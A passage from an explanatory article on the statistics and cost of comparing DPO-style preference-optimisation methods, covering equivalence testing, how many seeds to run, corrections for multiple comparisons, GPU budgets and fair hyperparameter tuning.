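The first two rows would both be "not significant" in an ordinary significance test, but only the second supports a claim of equivalence.

In Li's comparison of 20 DPO variants, the variant closest to DPO used a hinge loss and scored 0.1 points higher (p = 0.94). The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −2.7 to 2.9 points, so these runs could not show that the two losses perform within one point of each other, even if all five seeds were independent. The seeding bug puts that independence in doubt.

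The number of seeds needed can be estimated in advance. Suppose the methods are truly equal and both have standard deviation $s$ across seeds, so that the standard error of the difference is $s\sqrt{2/n}$. For an 80% chance of success, the margin must be about $1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93$ standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx 17\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

plus about one more run because the researcher must also estimate $s$.

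| Standard deviation across seeds | Seeds per method, margin of 1 point | Seeds per method, margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 11 | 4 |
| 1 | 18 | 6 |
| 2 | 70 | 18 |

These are best cases. With a standard deviation of 1 and a margin of 2, six seeds are enough if the methods are equal, but about 14 are needed if one is truly a point better.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, examined an earlier study that tested two training methods for equivalence with only two runs each. The methods differed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the test failed to show equivalence within a margin of 0.01 (p = 0.33). Knopov and Shvai calculate that such a small experiment would succeed only about 3% of the time, and that reaching 80% would have taken 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

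They recommend estimating the variation between seeds in a pilot experiment. A small pilot can easily underestimate this variation and so lead to too few runs. In their experiments, planning with an upper confidence limit instead of the pilot's own estimate made this much less common. They also point out that when every run is scored on the same test set, the result applies only to that test set, and running more seeds cannot show that the methods would be equivalent on other prompts.

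A margin chosen after seeing the results supports a weaker claim than one chosen beforehand. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its results would pass, and describes these figures as exclusion bounds rather than evidence of equivalence. It is useful to know that the data rule out a difference of 3 points or more, but the reader still has to decide whether a difference of 2.9 points would matter.

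### Correcting for many comparisons

A paper that compares many variants with DPO also needs to limit false positives. Besides the Bonferroni correction, which Li used, there are two common choices:

- Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, $k$, the next with 0.05 divided by $k-1$, and so on, stopping at the first failure. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and can only find more.
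- The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. It looks for the highest rank $i$ at which the p-value is at most $qi/k$, where $q$ is the accepted share, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values.

The choice of correction can change the conclusion. In Li's 19 comparisons, only SimPO differs significantly from DPO under Holm's method, as under Bonferroni. Under Benjamini-Hochberg with a false discovery rate of 10%, four variants do, because the fourth-smallest p-value, AlphaPO's 0.0204, is just below its limit of 0.0211. ORPO and DPOP then count as better than DPO, and AlphaPO and SimPO as worse. A researcher who picked the correction after seeing these p-values could therefore choose whether to report that any variant beat DPO.

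Li's design could also have been more efficient. Every comparison involves DPO, so extra DPO runs make all of them more precise. Giving DPO 24 of the 100 runs and each variant four, instead of giving every method five, would make the standard error of each comparison about 15% smaller if all methods vary equally between seeds.

To claim that all 19 variants are equivalent to DPO, a researcher can test each for equivalence at the 5% level without correcting for multiple comparisons, because the claim requires every variant to pass. The researcher does need a correction to claim equivalence for only the variants that pass.

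### What the protocol costs

Meng and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B with SimPO on about 50,000 examples in 16 hours of H100 GPU time. Li assumes a price of about $3 per GPU-hour, so one such run costs $48. For two methods with 24 configurations and five final seeds each, the training bill is:

| Stage | Runs | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 48 | 768 | $2,304 |
| Final seeds | 10 | 160 | $480 |
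| Total | 58 | 928 | $2,784 |

A machine with eight GPUs would finish in about five days. The total leaves out generating and judging the answers. It also assumes that DPO takes as long as SimPO, although DPO also runs a reference model. Each extra 10% of time per DPO run would add about $140. The time also depends on the hardware, and each of Gorbatovski and colleagues' configurations took 24 to 48 GPU-hours on older A100 chips.

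If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, five seeds per method give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2 points. Ten seeds per method would lower that difference to about 1.3 points and cost another $480. Showing that two methods are equivalent to within 1 point would take 18 seeds per method and raise the total cost to about $4,000. In the basic design, the search costs more than the seed runs.

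### Objections to equal-budget tuning

Giving each method the same number of configurations favours methods with fewer parameters, since 24 trials cover DPO's two main parameters more densely than SimPO's three. This is reasonable for a claim about a limited budget, because users also have to tune the extra parameter. For a claim about the best possible tuning, the researcher should keep adding trials until both methods stop improving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines a fair protocol as one that gives each algorithm "a comparable opportunity to perform well", which need not mean identical settings.

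A good default can also make it unnecessary to search over the extra parameter. On Llama 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues fixed SimPO's ratio of gamma to beta at 0.5, as its inventors recommend. On Mistral 7B they searched over gamma, and the best run had the same ratio. But that run also used the highest gamma they tried, so a larger one might have been even better.

Another objection is that settings tuned on a small model may not suit a larger one. Li found that rankings of methods at 3 billion parameters and below did not predict those at 7 billion, and recommended validating methods at the size users will deploy. Gorbatovski and colleagues' results suggest that small models can at least narrow the search for settings. Between the 3B and 8B Llama chat models, the best beta stayed the same for three of the eight methods and changed by a factor of 1.7 to 3.3 for the others. The best learning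 rate changed by at most a factor of 1.7 for any method.

Changing the task affected the best beta more than changing the model size did. Between summarisation and chat on the same 3B model, every method's best beta changed at least twofold, and ASFT's changed 200-fold. A researcher could therefore search widely on a small model with the intended data, then run a narrower search at full size. The evidence covers less than a threefold increase in size, so it offers little guidance on moving from 3 billion parameters to 70 billion.

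Full searches may also exclude researchers with little money. At $3 per GPU-hour, Gorbatovski and colleagues' 651 GPU-days would cost about $47,000. If cost grows in proportion to model size, the two-method example would cost about $22,000 for a model with 70 billion parameters. If reviewers demanded such experiments from everyone, only a few laboratories could afford to work in the field.

The protocol does not require a large model. Li's runs, mostly on models with up to 3 billion parameters, averaged about one GPU-hour, so 58 of them would cost less than $200. A group that cannot afford a search can still make a claim about default settings, as long as it says the claim is limited to those settings. Publishing results for every configuration would help poorer groups most, because they could choose better search ranges without repeating the search.

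Working well without tuning is a merit that a comparison of tuned methods can hide. Li defends published defaults partly because they reflect how practitioners work. A paper should therefore report robustness as a separate result. The expected score from a single random trial is one measure, provided the search ranges are in comparable units.

Defaults also need a fair test, because they are a product of tuning. Omi and colleagues derived defaults from their own searches and found that these also worked on other datasets and improved the first run on a new one. For preference objectives, a researcher could tune every method on the same few datasets, take each method's configuration with the best average score, and compare these defaults on a dataset that wasn't used to choose them.
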